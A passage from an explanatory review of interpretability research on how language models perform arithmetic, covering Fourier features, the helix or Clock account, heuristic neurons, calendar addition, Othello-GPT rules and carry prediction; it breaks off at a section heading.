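The _6 + _9 feature is also active in texts that contain no plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year of volume 36. *Polymer* began in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. The graph for this citation contained five of the features from the simple sums and two groups of features that carry information about the founding year. One group responds to journals founded around 1960 and the other to journals founded in years ending in 0, so the model splits the founding year into rough size and last digit as well.

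When the researchers replaced the _6 + _9 feature with one for _9 + _9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, matching the last digit of 9 + 9. The _6 + _9 feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and in a column of costs that rose by a fixed amount.

Sometimes the sum is only a step towards the answer. On the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which the model correctly completes with 27, the features for 4 + 5 push towards the output 9. Because the prompt also contains a multiplication, these features activate later ones that use the 9 to get 27.

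The model has memorised a lookup table for single digits, but these examples show that it applies the same table wherever a last digit is needed, rather than only recalling the answers to sums it has seen. How the model recognises that a citation calls for addition, and which numbers to add, remains unexplained.

### Numbers as a sum of waves

A year earlier, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) had found the same division between size and last digit, using different mathematics, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They studied GPT-2-XL, the 48-layer model described earlier, and trained it further on sums of two numbers, each up to 260, phrased in five different ways, until it got 99.74% of new sums right. They chose 260 so that every answer would fit in one token, since GPT-2-XL has single tokens only for numbers up to 520.

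Zhou and colleagues use the running example "Put together 15 and 93", whose answer is 108. They converted the output of each attention and MLP module into logits for all possible answers. Some modules gave higher logits to every number close to 108, which they call approximation. Others gave higher logits to every number that leaves the same remainder as 108 when divided by some fixed number, which they call classification. For instance, the MLP in layer 33 gave higher logits to all even numbers.

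Fourier analysis separates the two kinds of contribution. It rewrites any list of values, here the logits of the numbers from 0 to 520, as a sum of waves. The k-th wave has frequency k/520 and period 520/k, and it adds to the logit of each number n an amount

Aₖ · cos(2πk(n − nₖ)/520)

where Aₖ is the height of the wave and nₖ is a point where it peaks. Zhou and colleagues count waves with k of 50 or more as high-frequency, which means periods of 10.4 or less. Across the test set, the strongest high-frequency waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave of period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. A wave of period 10 peaks at all numbers with the same last digit. (On whole numbers, a wave of period 2.5 repeats every five steps, so it sorts them by their remainder after division by 5.)

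Long waves cannot pick out the exact number because they are too flat near the top. If a wave of period 520 peaks at 108, its value at 109 is less than 0.01% lower, so a tiny error in the wave's position would change which number comes out highest. A wave of period 10 loses 19% of its height over the same step, and a wave of period 2 goes from its highest point to its lowest. The long waves therefore give higher values to numbers in the right region, and the short waves pick out a number within it. In the example, the five strongest waves are enough to give 108 the highest total.

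The waves of periods 2 and 5 together determine the last digit. For example, 8 is the only digit that is even and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. The wave of period 10 adds no new information, but it widens the gap between the right answer and the other candidates.

### Filtering out the waves

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model uses these waves by removing either the low or the high frequencies from the outputs of the attention modules, the MLPs or both, while otherwise changing the outputs as little as possible. The unfiltered model scores 99.74%.

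| Frequencies removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (long periods) | 99.12% | 35.89% | 5.94% |
| High (short periods) | 78.36% | 98.10% | 27.08% |

The estimate of size comes mainly from the MLPs. Removing their low frequencies cuts accuracy to 35.89%, while removing those of the attention modules has little effect. The last digit depends more on attention, though the roles are less distinct. Removing high frequencies from the MLPs alone lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points, and removing them from attention alone lowers it to 78.36%, but removing them from both lowers it to 27.08%. The MLPs must therefore supply some of the same information, which the model can use when the attention modules don't provide it.

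The model's wrong answers are more informative than its scores, because they are the errors to expect if it intersects two partial answers and one of them is missing. Without low frequencies in the MLPs, its answers tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right but the size was wrong. Without high frequencies in attention, its answers were off by less than 6, so the size was about right but the last digit was wrong.

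Zhou and colleagues also looked at errors in models they had not trained further. When GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, got a sum wrong, the error was a multiple of ten 93% of the time. The figure was 73% for Microsoft's Phi-2, 87% for Google's PaLM-2, and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers could confirm the wave patterns inside GPT-J and Phi-2 but not inside the closed models. The errors are weak evidence that the closed models have these patterns, because someone who adds column by column and forgets to carry is also wrong by a multiple of ten.

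In *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers found waves, seen as peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, in the number representations of every system they examined, including Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3 and word lists from before transformers. The peaks appear even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. Fu and colleagues then trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same data. The LSTM had the stronger peak at period 10, but a linear probe could read the last digit no better than chance from the LSTM, while it worked well on the transformer. A peak is therefore necessary for a readable last digit but does not guarantee one. For GPT-2-XL, it is the filtering experiment that shows the model's answers depend on the waves.

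### The helix and the Clock

Zhou and colleagues described what each module contributes to the output. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tried to explain how a model gets from the two input numbers to their sum. They studied three models on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

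Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models represent a number a as a helix:

helix(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

B(a) is a list of nine values. The first is the number itself, which increases along a straight line. The other eight are the coordinates of points on four circles, two for each circle, with one circle per period. C is a table of weights, fitted to the model, that turns those nine values into a vector in the residual stream. With a single period, the line and the circle together would trace a helix. The circles with short periods give exact information about remainders, and the line and the circle with the longest period give the number's size.

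To add on a circle, one adds angles, as on a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. On the circle of period 10, each step is 36 degrees. The number 36 sits at 216 degrees, the position of 6, and 59 sits at 324 degrees, the position of 9. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. The same procedure works on the other circles:

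| Period | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The only number below 100 with these four positions is 95. For larger sums, the straight line is also needed to distinguish numbers such as 95 and 195, which have the same position on every circle.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this procedure the Clock algorithm, after earlier work on one-layer transformers that add on a single circle. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, they divide it into four steps:

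1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own positions in the text.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, with some help from attention.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, and a few heads, convert that helix into logits for the answer.

The evidence for the helix comes from a version of activation patching. The researchers ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation at that number. Inserting the full activation from the correct sum raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34 at the most effective layer. Inserting only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, and the four circles without the line raised it by 6.83. Using as many principal components as the helix has dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial raised it by 3.09. Principal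 components keep the directions in which activations vary most, while the helix does better by keeping the information the model uses for addition. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit anything.

The patching results also support the later steps. At some layers, a nine-value helix for a + b reproduced the last position's activation more effectively than a general summary with 27 values. Twenty of GPT-J's 448 attention heads accounted for about 84% of the heads' combined effect, and 11 of those 20 mainly carry the input helices to the last position.

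The gap is in step 3, where the actual adding takes place. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use trigonometric identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

but they could not isolate this computation in the model. The helix for a + b also explained less of the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B than of the other two models. And on three of five other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the statistical summary, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways as well.

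Ameisen and colleagues regard the size and last-digit paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku as a high- and low-precision version of the Clock, though some of the features they found, such as one for sums that start with 9, do not fit a description based on waves. Whether the Clock conflicts with the collection of rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in some of the same models depends partly on whether one is describing the models' representations or their neurons.

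### What happens in order and what happens at once

Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to read GPT-2-XL's provisional answer after each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was rarely correct but often within 10 of the correct one, and it became exact in later layers. One interpretation is that the model first estimates the answer and then uses the estimate to work out the last digit.

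The lens cannot establish that the last digit depends on the size estimate, because it shows only which answer scores highest at each layer. If information about size reaches the output directions first, the top answer will be roughly right whether or not the last digit depends on it. The interventions are a better test of dependence. GPT-2-XL still got the last digit right after researchers removed its size estimate, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku each path kept working without the other.

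Each path still runs in sequence. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a table entry can become active only after the model has extracted the last digits of the two numbers. In the Clock account, copying, combining and reading out happen in successive groups of layers, but the same layers handle all the periods. These models therefore compute the partial answers in parallel, each through a series of steps, and choose the final answer last because it depends on all of them.

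### Ordinary addition for months of the year

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. Language models represent the months in a circle, so the model could instead have rotated six places from August to reach February.

They tested the model on months, weekdays, hours of the day and plain sums. For additions of up to one full cycle, it answered 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions correctly. For each task, they searched the residual stream for a small set of directions that carry the starting point, the amount to add or the answer, then swapped only the activity along those directions between prompts. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month worked almost every time.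 For example, putting October from another question into "two months after April" made the model answer December. Just after that MLP, swapping the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, and swapping the answer worked instead. The other tasks gave similar results at the same layer.

Moving the intermediate result from one task to another shows that it is an ordinary number. When Feucht and colleagues put the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they put the result of "six months after August" into a sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Counting answers that were 100 too high, it gave the predicted number more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month. The model also represented 3 and 15 differently at this stage, although both correspond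 to March and would be the same if it were rotating around a circle of twelve.

The odd answer of 114 is consistent with the account of partial answers. Sums of months are always small, so the model may never need to represent the hundreds digit. When the result is used in a plain sum, nothing rules out 114.

The experiment also shows where some of the model's mistakes occur. Among the month questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the swap revealed the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of cases. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum back to a month. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how that conversion works.

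Just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18's MLP, are important for plain sums. They include almost all the neurons that matter for the calendar and clock questions. Setting the 28 to zero reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, none of which is the length of a week, a day or a year. For "four hours after 18:00", where the sum is 22, the groups compute in parallel that it leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, and of 2 when divided by 5, 10 or 20.

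On the calendar and clock questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons read the starting point through one input channel and the amount to add through another, then multiply the two. The identity for adding angles also requires products, so these neurons may carry out the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate, but this is a conjecture.

Two of the 28 neurons respond to parity. One is active when an even number and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers make an even sum. When Feucht and colleagues set only these two to zero, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. The circle of period 100 could in principle separate all these numbers by itself, but neighbouring numbers are less than four degrees apart on it, whereas they are on opposite sides of the circle of period 2. As in the shuffling models, parity contributes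 one bit, here the one that best separates a number from its neighbours. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account of the same work by the interpretability company involved, offers this explanation for the short periods but calls the matter "something of an open question".

Finally, Feucht and colleagues changed the answers by moving the activations to a different point on each circle. This worked across all the tasks, even though they had located the circles using only plain sums. But they had to make the circles about ten times larger than normal, which suggests that other information in the model also affects the answer. They tested only one model and only questions that count forwards, not questions such as "four months before July".

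### How common the pattern is

Many models represent numbers in this wave-like way. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that their number representations share the same 63 strongest frequencies. They also found that making the waves in a model more regular can reduce its arithmetic errors. However, *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 32B deviates from the pattern. Similar representations don't prove that two models add in the same way, and researchers have tested the adding itself in only a handful of models.

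Nearly all of this work uses sums whose answer fits in a single token. Some models write numbers one digit at a time, and every model has to split a long enough number across several tokens. The model then has to get each digit right separately, including any carry from the digits to its right. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a model adding three ten-digit numbers.

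Recent results on multiplication hint that models compute partial answers separately. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, had five small open models compute almost 17,000 products without tools. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of them right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one 92.7% of the time. Random guessing among the nine wrong digits would give 44.4%, because four of them share the right digit's parity. The model thus often seems to get the product's approximate size and a digit's parity right even when it gets the digit wrong.

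The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models, at just under 70%, and absent from the Llama and Gemma models. Llama and Gemma got fewer than 30% of the products right, so they may have been guessing too often for any pattern to show. However, the link between accuracy and parity is inconsistent, since the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B got more products right than Qwen3.5-2B but preserved parity less often. Bolton and colleagues analysed only the answers, and they propose patching and probing experiments to test whether the Qwen models compute parity separately.

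## Arithmetic from many small rules

The addition mechanisms in the previous section have only a few parts, such as a rough size and a last digit. In some of the same models, Nikankin and colleagues found a collection of rules involving thousands of neurons. They call it a "bag of heuristics" and distinguish it from a robust algorithm. Other researchers think the models run a definite algorithm, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm.

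### Finding the circuit in Llama 3 8B

Nikankin and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without training any of them further. Each prompt has two whole numbers from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operators and an equals sign, and every answer fits in one token. Llama 3 8B correctly answers 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions (ignoring remainders). GPT-J correctly answers only 23% of additions. The researchers looked for the circuit using only prompts that the model answers correctly, so their account of addition in GPT-J covers a minority of sums.

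Patching every attention head and MLP at every position shows which ones affect the answer. The first MLP processes each number separately. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, for example, and another to numbers ending in 8. A few attention heads then copy information to the equals sign. Three of these heads are used for all four operations: one attends to the first number, one to the operator and one to the second number. Addition, subtraction and division need six heads each, while multiplication needs 20. From about layer 16 of 32, the MLPs at the equals sign produce the answer, and a probe can read it there with high accuracy.

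To check that these components are enough, the researchers replaced the output of everything outside the circuit with its average over all arithmetic prompts. They then calculated a score called faithfulness:

F = (N_circuit − N_none) / (N_model − N_none)

N is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. N_model is its value for the intact model, and N_none is its value when averages replace every component. Faithfulness (F) averaged 0.96 over the four operations, which does not mean that the circuit gets 96% of answers right. If the correct answer has 96% of the highest logit, the circuit still outputs a different token, so a circuit could in principle have an F close to 1 and answer every prompt wrongly.

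Nikankin and colleagues then patched individual neurons in the later MLPs. Keeping the 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, was enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45% of each operation's important neurons were unique to it, so the researchers analysed the four operations as separate circuits.

### Matching neurons to rules

By looking at which pairs of numbers activate each neuron, the researchers identified five types of rule:

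| Type of rule | What the neuron responds to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in some interval | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | A number or the result leaves a certain remainder | The result is divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | A number or the result has certain digits in certain places | The result has 6 as its tens digit |
| Equal numbers | Both numbers are the same | In subtraction, the neuron favours 0 |
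| Several results | The result is one of a few unrelated values (division only) | The result is 4, 5 or 7 |

Some neurons raise the logits of answers that fit their rule, which Nikankin and colleagues call direct heuristics. For instance, the neuron for results between 150 and 180 raises the logits of numbers in that range. Indirect heuristics respond to a property of one of the two numbers, and often provide information to later layers. One neuron in layer 16 responds to additions of small numbers, but the number tokens it promotes most include 922, 169 and 322, which have no obvious connection to small sums.

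An automatic procedure tests whether a neuron matches a given rule. For example, one rule is that a subtraction's result is between 150 and 180. Of the 45,451 subtractions with numbers from 0 to 300 and no negative answer, 4,216 satisfy this rule. The procedure measures the neuron's activity on each subtraction and, because this rule is a direct heuristic, multiplies the activity by the logit that the neuron's output gives the correct answer. The neuron matches the rule if at least 60% of the 4,216 subtractions with the highest resulting values satisfy it. One neuron can match several rules.

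By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation match at least one rule. But the 60% threshold is much easier to reach for broad rules than for narrow ones. An unrelated neuron would have an overlap of about 9% by chance with the rule for 150 to 180, but about 50% with the rule "the first number is even". The procedure also tries many versions of each rule, which gives each neuron more chances to match. Nikankin and colleagues chose the threshold as a compromise between false matches and missed ones, and estimated the number of each by hand. Most of these neurons therefore have a recognisable pattern, but a rule may not describe each of them accurately.

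### How the rules produce 158

In "226 − 68 =", the neuron for results between 150 and 180 raises the logit of 158, but it also raises the logits of nearby numbers, so other rules must distinguish 158 from them. The table below shows a simplified example with four rules, each of which adds one point to every answer that fits it. Only the rule for 150 to 179 closely resembles a neuron described above.

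| Rule | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result from 130 to 159 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result from 140 to 169 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result from 150 to 179 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Only 158 satisfies all four rules, though no single rule identifies it. The example shows why a model might still answer correctly after losing some rules but not others. Without the rule for 140 to 169, 158 would still have the highest score, by three points to two. Without the last-digit rule, all ten numbers from 150 to 159 would tie. In a real model, hundreds of neurons contribute, with different strengths.

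### Removing the rules

Nikankin and colleagues used two ablation tests to check whether the model depends on these rules. In the first, they set all the neurons matching one rule to zero and tested the model on 100 prompts that the rule covers and 100 that it does not. Accuracy on the covered prompts fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on the others fell less. The drop was only partial because other rules also support the correct answer and some neurons do not respond to every prompt their rule covers.

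In the second test, they used the two numbers and the correct result of a single prompt to work out which rules should apply to it. Removing the neurons that best matched those rules lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of the relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

The second test is the better evidence because the researchers predicted which neurons would matter for a prompt without looking at the model's activity on it. It shows that the rule labels are informative about what the neurons do, but not that the neurons work independently, since removing the relevant parts of a coordinated algorithm would also do selective damage.

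### Why some answers are wrong

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether Llama 3 8B gets sums wrong because too few rules cover them. They compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it answered incorrectly. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of rules does not explain the errors.

The researchers then added up the contributions of all the rule neurons to the logit of the correct answer. The total was slightly higher for prompts the model got right. They conclude that the model fails mainly because its rule neurons raise this logit too little. A neuron may stay inactive on a prompt that its rule covers, or it may be active but barely raise the logit.

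This explanation is plausible, but the difference and the sample were both small. The comparison also leaves out how much the rules supported the wrong answer. Even when the rules strongly support the correct answer, the model can get the problem wrong if they support another number more.

### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether a model uses the same neurons for arithmetic written as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. They gave Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama models the same kinds of calculation in all three forms. Accuracy depended heavily on the form. Llama 3 8B got 75.4% of multiplications right as symbols, 96.9% as code and 65.3% as word problems.

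For each form, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer. The three rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, so the most important neurons tend to be shared. For addition and subtraction, keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLPs preserved nearly all the faithfulness once the researchers included enough of them. Removing them caused a sharp drop, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. In both tests the attention heads and earlier layers stayed intact, so the shared neurons perform only the last part of the calculation.

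Naganna and colleagues then looked at calculations that the model got right in one form but wrong in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the model usually fails because it activates the shared neurons incorrectly, not because it uses a different circuit. However, the activations come from layers where the model has already partly formed the answer, so the transfer may work partly by copying the answer itself. The experiment therefore shows that the failure occurs at or before those neurons, but not what went wrong.

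The rule labels were less stable than the neurons. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B matched exactly the same types of rule in all three forms, though 53.9% did for addition. Partial agreement was much higher, and because a neuron can match several types, a single borderline match can prevent exact agreement. Even so, the labels only approximately describe what a neuron does.

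### Is the collection an algorithm?

The evidence is hard to classify as algorithmic or heuristic. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a layer-by-layer account of addition in Llama 3 8B, lists the Clock algorithm of Kantamneni and Tegmark as evidence for algorithms and the Fourier analysis of Zhou and colleagues as evidence for heuristics, although both describe similar waves.

A collection of rules can be a general algorithm. Extend the simplified example so that a range of 30 numbers starts at every multiple of ten, and add a rule for each of the ten last digits. Let s be the correct result of a subtraction. The score of a candidate answer y is then

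score(y) = Σ_R [s in R]·[y in R] + Σ_d [s ends in d]·[y ends in d]

where R runs over the ranges, d runs over the digits 0 to 9, and a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The correct answer satisfies every active rule, so it scores four points. Any other number either has the wrong last digit or is at least ten away and outside one of the three active ranges, so it scores at most three. With 33 ranges and ten last digits, these rules would correctly subtract any two numbers up to 300, as long as the result is not negative.

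Each of these 43 rules is a heuristic, but together they give the right answer for every input and can be described briefly. Parallel computation often works this way. For example, a circuit that adds binary numbers consists of simple logical operations, none of which is recognisable as addition. So a model may still have an algorithm even if each neuron follows only a partial rule. The test is whether the rules cover every case and form a regular system.

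The formula also does not explain the hardest part, working out when a rule applies. A neuron can respond to a range of results by comparing the sizes of the two numbers. To respond to results that end in 8, it needs the result's last digit, which the model must first compute from the last digits of both numbers. Calling the neuron a last-digit rule does not explain how it gets that digit. The Clock account has a similar gap at the step that combines the two helices.

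Kantamneni and Tegmark did connect their account to individual neurons. They selected the 4,587 neurons in GPT-J that were most important for addition, about 1% of the total, and approximated each one's input with a formula. The formula used linear functions of the two numbers and their sum, along with waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they fed these approximations into the model and replaced all other neurons with their averages, the model performed roughly 75% as well as it did with the real inputs. Nikankin and colleagues would see a neuron with a period of 5 as following a remainder rule, and might see one with a long period as following a range rule.

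Feucht and colleagues' study of Llama 3.1 8B provides the clearest link between the two descriptions. For questions about hours, one of their 28 addition neurons has two input channels. One responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. This rule is narrow on its own, but the neuron belongs to a group with period 5, in which each neuron pushes the activations in its own direction within a plane. The pushes add up to a vector whose angle gives the remainder of the sum after division by five. The other groups do the same for their own periods, in planes at right angles to one another. The same neurons can therefore follow separate rules and carry out a coordinated calculation.

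Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves but call this "only a partial view", because the circuits they found contain other kinds of rule and handle all four arithmetic operations. For example, a neuron that responds when two numbers are equal does not fit naturally into the Clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark partly agree. They think Llama 3.1 8B probably uses a modified algorithm, partly because some of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B behave differently from those in GPT-J. They also accept that a model may combine the Clock with other methods.

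For addition, the two accounts largely describe the same computation at different scales. The bag of heuristics better describes the full range of operations, but the Clock better explains why so many of the addition rules have the same few periods. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* notes that researchers can find simple rules more easily than complex structures, which is a reason for caution about both kinds of evidence.

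### Local rules in Othello-GPT

The rules inside Othello-GPT, a small transformer that plays the board game Othello, look less like a regular system. The model has eight layers and 25 million parameters, and its developers trained it on random games to predict legal moves. The input lists only the moves, so the model has to work out which pieces are on the board and whose they are. A move captures the opponent's pieces that lie in a straight line between the new piece and another of the player's pieces.

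In 2024, researchers found a neuron in this model that follows a local rule. If someone has just played on square A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who moved. It does not respond to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. The rule doesn't depend on who owned the pieces on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct the mistake.

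Other neurons recognise arrangements that make a particular move legal. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 identified 75.2% of the 1,036 such arrangements almost perfectly. Removing one of these neurons changed the probability of the corresponding move only slightly, as expected if several rules support each move. The researchers' best guess was that the model uses many independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that it also contains a compact algorithm.

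A person writing an Othello program would use one capturing rule for the whole board, but a transformer has to check all the squares at once, so it needs a copy of any rule for each place where the rule might apply. Separate neurons for separate squares therefore don't by themselves show that the model lacks a general method. The incomplete check on B4 and C4 is better evidence, because an exact capturing rule would have to take into account who owns the pieces.

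Even so, the model's top choice is an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time. Nikankin and colleagues argue that heuristics can be enough to predict legal moves in a board game, but that no single heuristic is likely to work for every possible result in arithmetic. The simplified subtraction rules show that a combination of heuristics can work for every result, at least when the size of the numbers is limited.

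### Tests that could separate the two accounts

Testing a model on pairs of numbers it has never seen together can rule out a memorised table of answers, but the model should succeed whether it uses many small rules or a general algorithm. A rule about last digits applies to thousands of pairs, and the model can learn it from a fraction of them. GPT-2-XL's near-perfect accuracy on new sums is therefore compatible with either method. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix to 80% of the numbers and used it for patching on the remaining 20%, with almost no change in the results. The helix therefore describes numbers it was not fitted to, but this experiment does not test the model on unfamiliar sums.

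A harder test is to introduce a number that was missing from the arithmetic training. *Nothing from Something* (2026) trained GPT-2-style models on arithmetic with positive single digits and found that they could not generalise to zero. Training the models on ordinary text first did not solve the problem, but it roughly halved the number of examples with zero that they needed to reach the same accuracy. The result suggests that the models had not learned fully general arithmetic. But a model that used the Clock would also fail if it had not learned where to place zero on its circles, so the test does not distinguish between the two accounts.

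*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) starts from the philosopher Saul Kripke's puzzle about someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit ordinary addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives the usual sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. No finite list of correct sums can show which operation the person has learned. Barman and colleagues found that models trained on addition were nearly perfect on numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research often moved the collapse to longer numbers but did not eliminate it.

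They argue that a model that had learned the rule should be able to apply it to longer numbers, or at least get worse only gradually. This is evidence against column-by-column addition that works at any length. It is weaker evidence against the Clock, which depends on a model's representations of particular numbers and is not claimed to work beyond them.

Commercial models also make more mistakes on longer numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested leading models from 2025 on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits each. Accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came from misaligning the two numbers or from wrong carries in borderline cases. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokens hold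 up to three digits.

The carrying errors were roughly independent of one another. If a model fails at each borderline carry with probability p, it gets all n such carries in a sum right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A general procedure with unreliable steps would fail in this way. But Bie and colleagues looked only at the answers, which these models produced over several tokens. Nikankin and colleagues studied answers that fit in one token, so their account does not directly predict what happens in such sums.

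Within the single-token range, researchers can test every possible input. Llama 3.1 8B gave wrong answers to about 200 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. By the strict definition, it has not implemented a general algorithm even for this small set. But a model could make such errors by running a sound procedure with too little precision, so the errors themselves are more informative than their number.

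When GPT-J answered a sum with a wrong number, its answer was ten too low 45.7% of the time and ten too high 27.9% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the final step, where many neurons that favour the correct answer also favour numbers ten away from it. They first suspected failed carries, but answers that were ten too low were not especially common when the last digits added up to ten or more. The many-rules account can also explain the errors, as cases where the last-digit rules work but the range rules are too weak to choose between candidates ten apart.

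The accounts do differ on where errors should occur. If a model learns each rule separately, its rule for results ending in 8 might work well and its rule for results ending in 3 poorly, so errors should cluster on sums where particular rules have gaps. If it uses one procedure for all last digits, errors should depend mainly on how close the candidate answers' scores are, whatever the digit. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that fail to respond to some of the prompts their rules cover, which suggests such gaps. But their failure analysis compared only the total support from all rules, so it does not show whether gaps in particular rules predict which sums the model gets wrong.

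## Predicting carries from only one digit ahead

Nearly all the sums so far had answers that fit in one token. Many models instead write a number one digit at a time from the left, which creates a problem that pencil-and-paper addition avoids by starting on the right. To write the 4 in 147 + 255 = 402, the model must compute that the units produce a carry and that the tens pass it on, before it writes either of those digits. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models use a shortcut, predicting each carry from only the next column to the right.

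The next column usually determines the carry, but sometimes it leaves two possible values, and the model has no reliable way to choose between them.

### The rule and three sums

Let k be how many numbers there are to add, and t the sum of the digits in the next column to the right. That column may itself receive a carry from further right. The rule allows for any incoming carry from 0 up to

c_max = ⌊9k/10⌋

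which is the carry from a column of k nines (the brackets mean rounding down). The carry into the current column is then either

⌊t/10⌋ or ⌊(t + c_max)/10⌋

If the two values agree, the carry is settled. If they differ, the rule picks one at random with equal probability.

When adding two numbers, the maximum carry, c_max, is 1. In 147 + 293, the tens digits sum to 13, so the tens column carries a 1 whether or not it receives one from the units. The rule correctly gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 as the first digit. In 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, so the tens column carries a 1 only if it receives one. The first digit could therefore be 3 or 4, and the rule cannot determine which because it does not use the units digits. This ambiguity arises only when the tens digits sum to 9.

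Adding more numbers makes larger carries possible, so more sums are ambiguous. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, c_max is 3 and the tens digits sum to 28. The tens column could total 28 to 31, so the carry into the hundreds column is 2 or 3 and the first digit of the answer is 8 or 9. The answer is 901, and the rule gets the first digit right half the time.

### Where Mistral and Gemma go wrong

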